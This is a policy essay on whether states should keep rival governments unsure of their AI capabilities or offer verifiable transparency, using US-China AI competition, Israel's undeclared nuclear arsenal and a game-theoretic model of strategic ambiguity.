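# Strategic ambiguity versus verified transparency about national AI capabilities

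## What rivals can see of each other's AI

The United States and China produce the most capable artificial intelligence in the world, and both governments count it as a source of military and economic power. Officials in Washington can test any AI model that a Chinese company releases, but not the models that Chinese laboratories keep to themselves, so they do not know how good those are. Officials in Beijing have the same problem with the laboratories in San Francisco. This uncertainty could lead the two countries to slow down or to hurry.

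Governments can partly control how uncertain rivals are about their AI. A state can practise strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving rivals unsure of its capabilities or intentions. Or it can offer verified transparency, disclosing information that rivals can check without trusting the state.

People who favour ambiguity claim that a government will think twice before attacking or provoking a rival whose strength it cannot judge, so the rival can deter it without building and displaying everything it could. People who favour transparency claim that a government that cannot see its rival's models will plan for the worst and speed up its own work, which alarms the rival in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

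### Hiding, hinting and showing

Secrecy in the strict sense means hiding a capability so that rivals do not know it exists. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China, in a huge data centre in Shanghai. A Bloomberg investigation revealed the installation in November 2026, and Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) summarised the findings.

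Opacity is different because everyone already believes the capability exists, and its owner neither confirms nor denies it. The nearest case in AI involves two American companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on the companies' internal debates. The sources described unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything on sale. Spokespeople for both companies responded with remarks about safety and did not address the comparison.

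Strategic ambiguity is the broader policy, and it can use silence, hints or contradictory statements. A defence ministry would be practising it if it announced an AI system for cyberattacks but refused to say what the system could break into. The word "deliberately" in the definition matters for AI because companies also keep models back for commercial reasons, or because they think them unsafe, and the resulting doubt may not be part of any government's foreign policy.

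A bluff makes rivals believe in a capability that does not exist. A company or government would be bluffing if it published an opening date for a giant data centre, knowing that the site would be an empty field on that date.

Transparency is verified only when someone other than the owner can check what the owner discloses. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro with a list of test scores and an account of how it had reduced the model's hacking skills. Moonshot had not yet published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so outsiders had to take the scores on trust, as Maier (2026) pointed out at the time in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Once the weights came out on November 4, anyone with enough hardware could run the model and test it. Governments also run such tests. American and British institutes tested the model's predecessor in July, according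 to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A rival's AI capabilities are easier to verify than its intentions. In principle, a test could settle whether Moonshot has a stronger model on its servers. But testing can't settle how a rival will use a model. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons, as reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chen could not have learned from any test of these models what Americans would do with them, because the same skill can be used to find flaws to patch or to attack.

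A state may also deliberately leave unclear how it would respond to, say, the theft of a model or the sabotage of a data centre. This is called calculated ambiguity. The United States' refusal to say whether it would fight for Taiwan is an example, though most people call it "strategic ambiguity". A state could let inspectors into all its laboratories and still leave its rivals uncertain about how it would respond.

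### Chips and data centres

National AI capability has several layers, from hardware up to what laboratories and armed forces do with finished models. Rivals can generally see less at each higher layer. The main exception is released models, which outsiders can examine more closely than anything else.

AI capabilities rest on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Compute is hard to hide from satellites because it takes up land and electricity. *Data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the power, compute and cost of large sites from satellite imagery, building permits and knowledge of how data centers are built. The method is roughly to estimate a site's power from its buildings, then the number of chips from its power. For example, if a site's cooling and electrical equipment could support 140 megawatts, and each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts including its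 share of the servers and cooling, the site has room for about 100,000 chips. A picture of the roof cannot show whether the owner has installed that many.

Satellite imagery is good at exposing false or overoptimistic announcements. The firm SynMax compared images of American building sites with their published schedules and found that nearly 40 percent of the data centre projects due in 2026 were running more than three months late, according to Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica report. Some sites lacked the cleared ground and foundations that their schedules called for. Industry executives blamed shortages of electricians and pipe fitters, so the schedules seem to have been optimistic rather than deceptive. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using the same method,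 as one tool among several, to monitor future international agreements on AI.

Public coverage of AI data centres has large gaps, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American sites in its database at launch held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million "H100-equivalents" delivered worldwide, a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The gap is bigger for China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that draws on Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites out of 86, which it attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where data centres are being built. The gap may be closing a little, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger and its implications for China's supply of compute. American and Chinese intelligence agencies have their own satellites and presumably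 see more than hobbyists and think tanks do, but how much more is secret.

Chips are also small enough to smuggle, and customers can rent them remotely. *Covert Compute*, by Kondi (2026) of the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. This is one analyst's estimate, and it could be well off because the people involved in the trade have strong reasons to hide it. If it is even roughly right, a satellite survey of China would undercount the compute available to Chinese laboratories, because the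 rented chips are in other countries.

Spying presumably fills some of these gaps, but the public hears about it mainly when a case is exposed. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, had a senior executive whom the US government suspects of being a Chinese spy. Even if correct, the suspicion doesn't show what Beijing learned.

### Training runs

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Outsiders can see that a data centre is using electricity, but the same data centre can train a model one month and run models for customers the next. They therefore tend to learn about a training run afterwards, from the resulting model or from a government that discloses it.

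Both happened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The White House said Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and had used data taken from American laboratories by distillation. In distillation, as Chris McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), a company sends another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire adds that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, and that its phrasing resembles Claude's. This suggests distillation, but the internet is full of text that Claude wrote, and a model trained on enough of it might pick up the same habits. A rival can learn something from such traces about where a model came from, but very little about a training run still in progress.

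### Released models

Once a model is on the market, a foreign government can test it as any customer can. For most American models, this means sending questions and scoring the answers, usually on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Chinese models are more open to inspection because most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. American testers can therefore examine the models' internals as well as their answers.

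Rivals have many AI developers to track. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. Test scores also give only a rough measure of how many months one model lags another. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two participants matched the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models by the score thresholds they had crossed. The lag was five months against some of those models and eight to nine months against others, and one of the two participants acknowledged that some of the thresholds may be judgement calls. Developers can also tune a model to a public test, or let the test's questions slip into the training data. So published scores, the easiest evidence to get, may make the follower look closer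 than it is.

### Unreleased models

An unreleased model is one that a developer has or uses but has not offered to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from "internally deployed" ones, which do privileged work inside a laboratory (research, evaluations, upkeep of core systems) whether or not the public can also use them. Unreleased models are harder for a rival to assess because there is nothing to buy or download.

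Information about unreleased models gets out through employees who talk to reporters and through the models' results. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. A reader in Beijing can infer from such a proof that the model is extraordinary at mathematics, but not how well it would plan a cyberattack or how much it costs to run. A Chinese-language summary of Mills's story, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大* (2026), was on a major Chinese news portal the same day.

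Rivals may well see less of each other's AI in future. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One reason for secrecy was the head start such a model would give its owner. Another was to prevent distillation, since a rival cannot copy the answers of a model it cannot question. On the other side, participants mentioned the pull of revenue, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting. The sample is small, but the risk of distillation gives companies a reason to hide their best work from the foreign competitors whose governments most want to know about it.

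### Use inside laboratories and armed forces

How laboratories use their own models is the hardest thing for rivals to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that if a laboratory uses its best model for AI research, the models it releases next year depend on what that model achieves this year, and that no outside observer can scrutinise the choices involved. The paper also finds gaps in domestic rules on internal use, partly because the rules blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment". A government may therefore have only a partial view of its own country's laboratories and find it hard to give a rival a full account, even if it wanted to.

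Military AI can require very little hardware. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Chang Guang, a satellite company that Washington accuses of helping Iran attack American forces, used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train software to spot military targets. According to *Nvidia Chips Trained AI at Chinese Firm* (The Intellectualist, 2026), the story came from documents that CNBC reporters found. Sixteen chips fit in a couple of servers, which no satellite would pick out. Counting data centres is a decent guide to who can train the largest models, but it is close to useless for detecting a narrow military tool like this one.

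### The position in December 2026

American companies lead in AI, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. The capability gap, the distance between two states' AI capabilities, is usually measured in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

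Estimates of the gap vary with the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months overall in May, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that British government testers found a lag of four to seven months in cyber. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Chinese state media prefer a percentage, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. On the index that Raschka used in December, the scores of 337 and 368 differ by about 8 percent. Neither percentage means much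 by itself, because the size of a point depends on how the scale was built.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka acknowledges that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the American companies are holding back more than the Chinese ones, the real gap is wider than 93 days. If Moonshot or DeepSeek also has a stronger unreleased model, the gap might be narrower. Neither government can tell from published scores which is the case.

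## Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal as a model

Israel has almost certainly had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but no Israeli government has officially confirmed or denied it. Outside estimates range from about 90 to 400 warheads. Israel's policy is the standard example of opacity, and people who think a state can restrain its rivals without displaying its strength often cite it.

### A pledge with two meanings

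Israel secretly began building a nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. American officials did not work out its purpose until December 1960, according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), a history based on declassified American documents. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations arranged yearly inspections to check that Israel was not making weapons there, but the Israelis hid enough from the inspectors to be within reach of a bomb by late 1966.

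In the 1960s, Israeli leaders promised that their country would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Cohen writes in *Crossing the Threshold* that David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, used this wording in 1962. Shimon Peres repeated it a year later in answer to a question from President Kennedy, and Prime Minister Levi Eshkol put it in writing in a memorandum with the United States in March 1965. Israel left the word "introduce" vague. Cohen thinks that at this stage the promise ruled out at least testing, producing and possessing nuclear weapons, and Eshkol told the Israeli parliament in May 1966 that Israel had none.

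The vagueness began to matter in November 1968, when the United States was selling Israel F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued that possessing nuclear weapons counted as introducing them. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, replied that a state introduced them only by testing and publicly declaring them. Warnke said years later that this answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb. The two men never agreed on a definition. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) reports that each government reserved its own definition in the letters that completed the sale.

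### The understanding of 1969

Richard Nixon became president two months later, and most of his senior officials wanted to stop the Israeli programme. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in July 1969 that failing to apply pressure would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". The obvious way to apply pressure was to threaten to withhold the Phantoms, which Israel badly wanted. Nixon refused to do this, so his officials could ask Rabin for assurances but had nothing to bargain with.

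Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had meanwhile drafted a less ambitious policy. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969), he reasoned that the United States could not control the programme and might not want to try, but might persuade the Israelis to keep it secret. He thought secrecy would meet the American objective because the programme's international implications "are not triggered until it becomes public knowledge".

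Fox News' *Newly Released Documents Show Nixon White House Concerns About Israeli Nukes* quotes other passages from the same files that explain the reasoning. American officials expected Arab states to try to match an Israeli bomb if the programme became known. The Soviet Union, which backed several of those states, might not want to pay for that effort, so its leaders might "have an incentive not to know". One group of officials considered asking Israel only not to publicise a finished weapon, and remarked that they might not want to put the objective that way, "even to ourselves".

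Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, met alone on September 26, 1969. No record of their conversation has been found in either country's archives, so historians infer what was said from what followed. Kissinger noted afterwards that Nixon had stressed his main concern: that Israel make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons and start no test programme, which matched Rabin's definition of "introduction". In February 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House later ended the inspections at Dimona without telling the lower-level officials who were still trying to arrange the next one. The National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that obtained many of these documents, adds that in 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence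 was convinced of it.

### Censorship and Vanunu

Israel also had to limit what its own citizens said about the arsenal. Israeli journalists submit articles on nuclear matters to a military censor and usually attribute any mention of the weapons to "foreign reports". These practices prevent statements at home that other governments might treat as an admission, though they do little to keep the facts from foreigners or from Israelis who read foreign newspapers.

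In October 1986, the Sunday Times of London published the account and photographs of Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona. Experts who studied his material for the newspaper concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 weapons, many more than most outsiders had supposed. Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, kidnapped Vanunu in Italy and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. The conviction more or less confirmed his story, since governments seldom jail people for revealing secrets that are false. But the Israeli government still did not officially acknowledge having the weapons, so other governments did not have to respond as if it had.

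The policy also survived a slip by Prime Minister Ehud Olmert. In a German television interview in December 2006, he accused Iran of wanting to have nuclear weapons like America, France, Israel and Russia. His aides said he had been listing responsible nations.

### The argument in premises

The case for opacity as a restraint on arms races rests on three premises:

1. Rivals believe in the arsenal firmly enough for it to deter them.
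2. Because the owner does not acknowledge the arsenal, rival leaders face less public pressure to match it.
3. A patron that officially opposes the spread of such weapons can go on supporting the owner, because nothing forces the patron to take notice.

If all of these assumptions hold, the owner gets the protection of a declared arsenal without provoking an arms race or losing its ally. Historians have many American documents showing how the United States, Israel's patron, thought about the arsenal. They have far less evidence of what Arab and Iranian leaders thought, which they would need to judge whether the arsenal deterred Israel's rivals and whether Israel's silence made them less inclined to match it.

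### Whether the arsenal deterred attacks

Before the bomb was ready, Israeli leaders feared Dimona would attract an attack. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, publicly threatened war over the programme in early 1966. Rabin, then chief of staff, told colleagues that the site was an ideal target for a limited attack and that the whole world might support Egypt. Reconnaissance aircraft flew over Dimona at high altitude on May 17 and May 26, 1967, and the Israeli air force could not intercept them. Cohen thinks Egypt may have come very close to bombing the site on May 26 or 27, before Nasser called the attack off.

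Israeli teams reacted by hurriedly assembling their first nuclear devices, two or three according to the Middlebury Institute. Some officials drew up a plan to set them off in the Egyptian desert as a demonstration.

Hassan Elbahtimy of King's College London, working mostly from Egyptian sources, found that Dimona played only an incidental part in Egypt's plans, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019). If Cohen is right instead, a suspected and unfinished programme nearly provoked a preventive attack. Neither account has Egypt holding back for fear of an Israeli bomb. The devices could hardly have deterred anyone in any case, because Israel was still practising secrecy rather than opacity, and even policymakers in Washington did not know about them.

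Israel had nuclear weapons by October 1973, but Egypt and Syria attacked anyway. They fought for the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied in 1967, and did not try to conquer Israel itself. A defender of opacity can argue that fear of nuclear weapons set this limit, but the Egyptian army also had conventional reasons to stay near the Suez Canal, where its anti-aircraft missiles protected it from Israeli aircraft. When it advanced beyond their range, it lost heavily. Fear of nuclear weapons and fear of the Israeli air force would have led to much the same war plan, so the plan is weak evidence for either.

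Some writers claim that Israel armed its Jericho missiles with nuclear warheads during the worst days of the 1973 war, perhaps as a signal. INSS's *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, an Israeli study, calls the claim mistaken. Cohen and Burr likewise write that the government was careful not to display its nuclear capability publicly, in word or deed. If these accounts are right, any nuclear deterrence during the war came from what Arab leaders already believed.

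The Gulf War of 1991 seems to offer better support for opacity, though Israel's undeclared arsenal is only one possible reason for Iraq's restraint. Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, none with an unconventional warhead, according to *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2017). Saddam Hussein may have held back his chemical weapons because he feared Israeli nuclear retaliation, but he also had reason to fear the United States. In a talk summarised by The Washington Institute, the historian David Palkki described the American warning of January 1991 as the most widely accepted explanation. Saddam may also never have meant to use chemical weapons first. His April 1990 threat to burn half of Israel was conditional on Israel striking first, as *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) notes. Golov argues that claims about deterrence need evidence from the Iraqi side,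 and some exists in the more than 800 Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003.

But the 43 missiles did land, and the arsenal has not stopped conventional attacks since. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, Iranian missiles hit Dimona and Arad, two cities close to Israel's nuclear site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Israel's nuclear weapons therefore deter, at most, invasion and attacks with weapons of mass destruction. This may be all Israel wants from them, but it is a much narrower effect than making rivals cautious in general.

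### Whether silence kept rivals from arming

Iraq is the best-documented case of a rival trying to match Israel's unacknowledged arsenal. In 1981, Saddam spoke of protecting Iraqis from being "held hostage" by scientific advances in Iran and Israel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011). He had been more aggressive in private at a meeting in March 1979, where he explained that Iraqi nuclear weapons would neutralise Israel's presumed ones, allowing Iraq to wage a conventional war, according to an article in Israel Hayom. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) conclude that he wanted the bomb mainly for such offensive purposes, though he also thought it would make Iraq safer.

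Saddam Hussein did not need Israel to announce its nuclear arsenal before he acted on his belief that it existed. The premise about public pressure applies only to leaders who would rather not build a bomb and want an excuse for their restraint, not to a dictator who wants a bomb for his own reasons.

Libya, Syria and Iran also had programmes. Libya bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and gave its programme up in 2003. Syria built a reactor, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in 2007. Iran stopped short of building a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran for a time treated the ability to build one as a deterrent, until its leaders concluded that brandishing it could invite an attack. It is hard to say how much Israel's arsenal influenced these programmes. Iran, for instance, had fought an eight-year war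 with Iraq and regarded the United States as an enemy.

Egypt is the strongest evidence that an undeclared arsenal does not always lead rivals to build their own. It was the most powerful Arab state and fought Israel again after 1967, yet it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never built a bomb. Israel's silence, the 1979 peace treaty and the American aid that came with the treaty may each have made this restraint easier to defend to the Egyptian public.

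None of Israel's regional rivals has nuclear weapons today, but Israel used force to help prevent them from getting any. It bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and attacked Iran's nuclear facilities together with the United States in 2025 and 2026. This makes it difficult to credit Israel's silence about its own arsenal with preventing an arms race.

### The patron that looked away

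The premise about the patron has the strongest support. American officials wrote that they could live with an undeclared arsenal, and they acted accordingly for more than half a century. US law also creates a motive for keeping quiet, because the Symington and Glenn amendments restrict aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons or the means to make them outside the treaty's rules. A critic of disclosure warned in June 2026 that a formal American finding about Israel would cut off nearly all of its yearly aid of about $3.8 billion.

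Kissinger warned in his memorandum that the arrangement would leave the United States with an "indefensible record" of complicity and would let Israel indirectly reveal what it had without breaking any promise. The outcome also depended heavily on who was in charge. Kissinger had told his staff that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. A president who agreed with Packard might well have withheld the jets.

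### What a declaration would have done

Israel has never openly declared its arsenal, so nobody can compare its rivals' behaviour before and after a declaration. Attacks that a government considered and dropped also leave little evidence, particularly where the archives are closed. Over the same decades Israel also had a superior conventional army, American support and, from 1979, peace with Egypt, any of which might explain what people attribute to opacity.

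India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan, which had long been able to build its own, tested within three weeks under heavy public pressure. This fits the idea that a public display pushes a rival to respond in kind. But Washington eventually accepted India's declared arsenal, and by 2006 it was negotiating a nuclear deal with New Delhi, which Cohen and Burr contrast with the silence over Israel. Kissinger's fears about an open Israeli bomb may have been justified in 1969 but not in later decades.

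In *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (1982), the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman argued that Israel should declare its arsenal, because rivals who know what weapons it has and when it would use them can be deterred more reliably than rivals who have to guess. He also thought an open deterrent would make it safer for Israel to withdraw from the occupied territories, which it valued as buffers against invasion. The 1973 war gives Feldman some support, since the undeclared arsenal failed to prevent an attack. But Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although Britain had declared its nuclear weapons decades earlier. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the territory at stake is a desert or a few islands, whether or not the weapons have been declared.

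Cohen and Burr wrote in 2006 that Israel's taboo on discussing its nuclear weapons conflicts with the principles of modern liberal democracy, and that nobody can properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East while one state does not acknowledge its weapons. The democratic objection could hold even if opacity deterred perfectly, because Israeli voters would still have little say over weapons that could decide whether their country survives.

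Thirty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives raised a similar complaint in May 2026, while American forces were at war with Iran alongside Israel. *Congressman Castro Leads Group of 30 Lawmakers in Demanding End to Ambiguity* (2026), published by Joaquin Castro's office, sets out their argument that Congress has a duty to understand the nuclear balance and the risk of escalation, and that Washington cannot have a coherent policy on Iranian or Saudi nuclear ambitions while staying silent about Israel's. Among other things, they asked whether Israel had told the United States its red lines for using nuclear weapons in the war, which an ally needs to know to plan for escalation.

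In its reply, the State Department referred the members to the Israeli government, Castro complained in *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*. At a hearing in June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Castro that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. Rubio would not give the American government's view in public, but offered to discuss it in a classified setting.

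### How far the model fits AI

The unreleased models of American laboratories resemble Israel's arsenal in that outsiders assume they exist and the companies avoid discussing how capable they are. A government that wanted to copy Israel would tell its laboratories to keep avoiding the subject. There are several reasons to doubt that this would work.

Israel's rivals did not need precise knowledge of its arsenal. The estimates of 90 and 400 warheads are far apart, but 90 would be enough to destroy any of Israel's enemies, and a maintained warhead does the same damage twenty years after its assembly. An Arab general could rely on a rough assessment from 1975 for the rest of his career. AI capabilities change quickly. The best Chinese open-weight model trails the released American ones by only about three months, so an assessment just a few months old would already be badly out of date. Some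 capabilities also lose value over time. A model that is good at breaking into today's software becomes less threatening as defenders patch the flaws it exploits, unless the model improves too.

Rivals also knew what an Israeli bomb would do because they had seen Hiroshima and other countries' tests, so Israel could deter them without a test of its own. But nobody has seen a war in which one side had far better AI. A rival told only that an unreleased model is very powerful might fear a catastrophe or be unconcerned, and the model's owner would have trouble predicting which.

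The bargain with Nixon required Israel not to test or declare its nuclear weapons, and to keep them out of sight. Nuclear weapons can still serve their purpose under those conditions because they deter without being used. AI companies, however, make money when people use their models, and they advertise what the models can do. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the result revealed a capability, much as a nuclear test would. A government could still hide a military system or a laboratory's strongest model, but rivals would guess at its capabilities from the products on sale. Leaks would also help them. Vanunu, a single technician, leaked details of Israel's program almost two decades after it assembled its first devices, while one news story in 2026 about unreleased American models drew on more than two dozen sources.

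Public pressure also works differently with AI. Israel's silence might have helped an Egyptian leader who preferred not to build a bomb resist demands for one. Chinese leaders, however, want advanced AI for their economy as well as their army, so they would have strong reasons to pursue it even if no American model frightened anyone. Silence about unreleased models would also not hide the released ones, which already give the Chinese public and Chinese companies something to catch up with.

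Neither the United States nor China needs a patron to tolerate ambiguity about its AI capabilities. A smaller country that trains models on American chips might need American tolerance, and officials in Washington might prefer not to ask what it is training. This is probably the closest AI could come to the 1969 arrangement between the United States and Israel.

Israel's opacity depended on rivals being fairly sure that it had the bomb. The United States and China do not doubt that the other has powerful AI. They want to know who leads, by how much, and in which skills, and silence leaves those questions open. If Israel's arsenal deterred anyone, it did so because they were confident that it existed. Israel's history therefore offers little support for the claim that real doubt about a rival's capabilities makes governments more careful.

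Israel's nuclear programme before 1967 may be a better guide to AI than the finished arsenal. Outsiders knew that Dimona existed and could see the programme advancing, but did not know how close it was to a bomb. Israeli leaders spent those years worrying about an air raid. They could expect the danger to pass once they had a working weapon, whereas AI development has no obvious end point.

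## Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Israel's rivals were fairly sure that it had the bomb. A state without such weapons might still get some protection if its rivals suspect that it has them, and it would save the cost of building them. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) makes the strongest formal case for this idea. In its game-theoretic model, a small country and the big power that threatens it can both be better off if the small country refuses arms inspections.

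### How the game works

Country A is a big power with advanced weapons, and country B is a small one without them. They move in this order:

1. A's leader may send B a message, which costs nothing and commits him to nothing.
2. B secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
3. B learns whether the programme worked, then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
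4. A's leader decides whether to attack.

Only A's leader knows how much he would gain from an attack. A dove would lose by attacking even an unarmed B, and a hawk would gain so much that he attacks whether or not B is armed. An opportunist attacks only if B is unarmed.

B knows whether it has weapons and whether its leader is normal or "crazy", the economists' word for someone who might, for example, share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot determine which kind of leader B has.

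An unarmed B refuses inspectors because opportunists would attack if they knew the truth. An armed B also refuses, even though its weapons would otherwise scare opportunists off, because displaying them would make its leader look crazy. A crazy leader has the most to gain from keeping his weapons in peace, so A would take an unexpected display as a sign of one, and opportunists and even some doves would then attack. Since armed and unarmed countries both refuse, A learns nothing from a refusal.

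This is one equilibrium of the game, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In another, B's weapons always come to light, so an unarmed B would be an easy target and B always tries to build them. Doubt makes building less urgent, so B builds only some of the time if it is normal and the programme is expensive enough.

### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and leave out the small chance that B's leader is crazy. Half of A's possible leaders are doves, 40 percent are opportunists and 10 percent are hawks. B loses 10 points if it is attacked while unarmed and 5 if it is attacked while armed. B also loses 0.5 points if it runs the weapons programme, which works half the time.

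If everyone can see B's weapons, an unarmed B faces a 50 percent chance of attack from opportunists and hawks, while an armed B has only the hawks to fear. The weapons programme reduces B's expected loss from attack from 5 points to 2.75. This reduction is much larger than the 0.5 points B gives up to run the programme, so B always arms.

Now suppose that B refuses inspectors. An opportunist gains 2 points by attacking an unarmed B. If B is armed, attacking leaves him with −10, which is 8 points worse than the −2 he gets by holding back. Holding back still leaves him with −2 because an armed B is some danger to A even in peace. The opportunist breaks even when the chance that B is armed is 20 percent, because 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8. B can create that much doubt by paying for the programme only 40 percent of the time.

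In equilibrium, a quarter of the opportunists still attack. Together with the hawks, they bring the chance of an attack to 20 percent. At that level, the programme saves B an expected 0.5 points (0.2 × 0.5 × 5), the same amount B gives up to run it. The table compares the results, assuming that a hawk gains 20 points from attacking and that A loses 12 points by fighting an armed B.

| | Weapons always visible | Doubt |
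|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is armed | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that A attacks | 30% | 20% |
| B's average result | −3.25 | −2 |
| A's average result, if a dove | −1 | −0.4 |
| A's average result, if an opportunist | 0 | −0.4 |
| A's average result, if a hawk | 14 | 17.6 |

Doves and hawks prefer doubt because they have already decided what to do, and they would rather B were unarmed. Doubt causes the opportunist to make mistakes, as he sometimes spares an unarmed B and sometimes attacks an armed one. But even he can do better with doubt. If A loses 6 points instead of 2 when at peace with an armed B, and 16 instead of 12 when fighting one, the opportunist's average is −2 with visible weapons and −1.2 with doubt.

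Whether A gains from doubt also depends on the cost of B's programme. If it is so expensive that B would not build even under inspection, A loses nothing by insisting on inspectors. If it is very cheap, B builds anyway, and doubt only hides useful information from A. Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of A gains from doubt when the cost is in between. B does not always gain, because some opportunists attack an armed B that they would have left alone if they had seen its weapons.

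### Asking for inspections

A's opening message can be tough, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or conciliatory. In a third equilibrium, B always tries to build weapons after a tough message and admits inspectors if it succeeds. Its visible weapons then deter opportunists. After a conciliatory message, B tries to build less often and reveals nothing, so doubt about whether it is armed still deters some opportunists.

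The opportunists who most want to know whether B is armed send the tough message, even though it makes B more likely to arm. Doves send the friendly message, but so do hawks, because they also want B to stay weak. B can therefore trust a friendly message only if hawks are rare compared with doves. In the example, hawks make up one sixth of the two groups. If that share of friendly messages led to an attack, the programme would be worth about 0.42 points to B, less than it costs. If 15 percent of all leaders were hawks and half were still doves, the programme would be worth about 0.58 points, and B would build it whichever message it heard.

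All this assumes that inspectors are cheap and never wrong. Baliga and Sjöström chose that assumption to show that inspections can encourage arming even when they work perfectly, though those in Iraq did not.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Baliga and Sjöström use Saddam Hussein as an example. He told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

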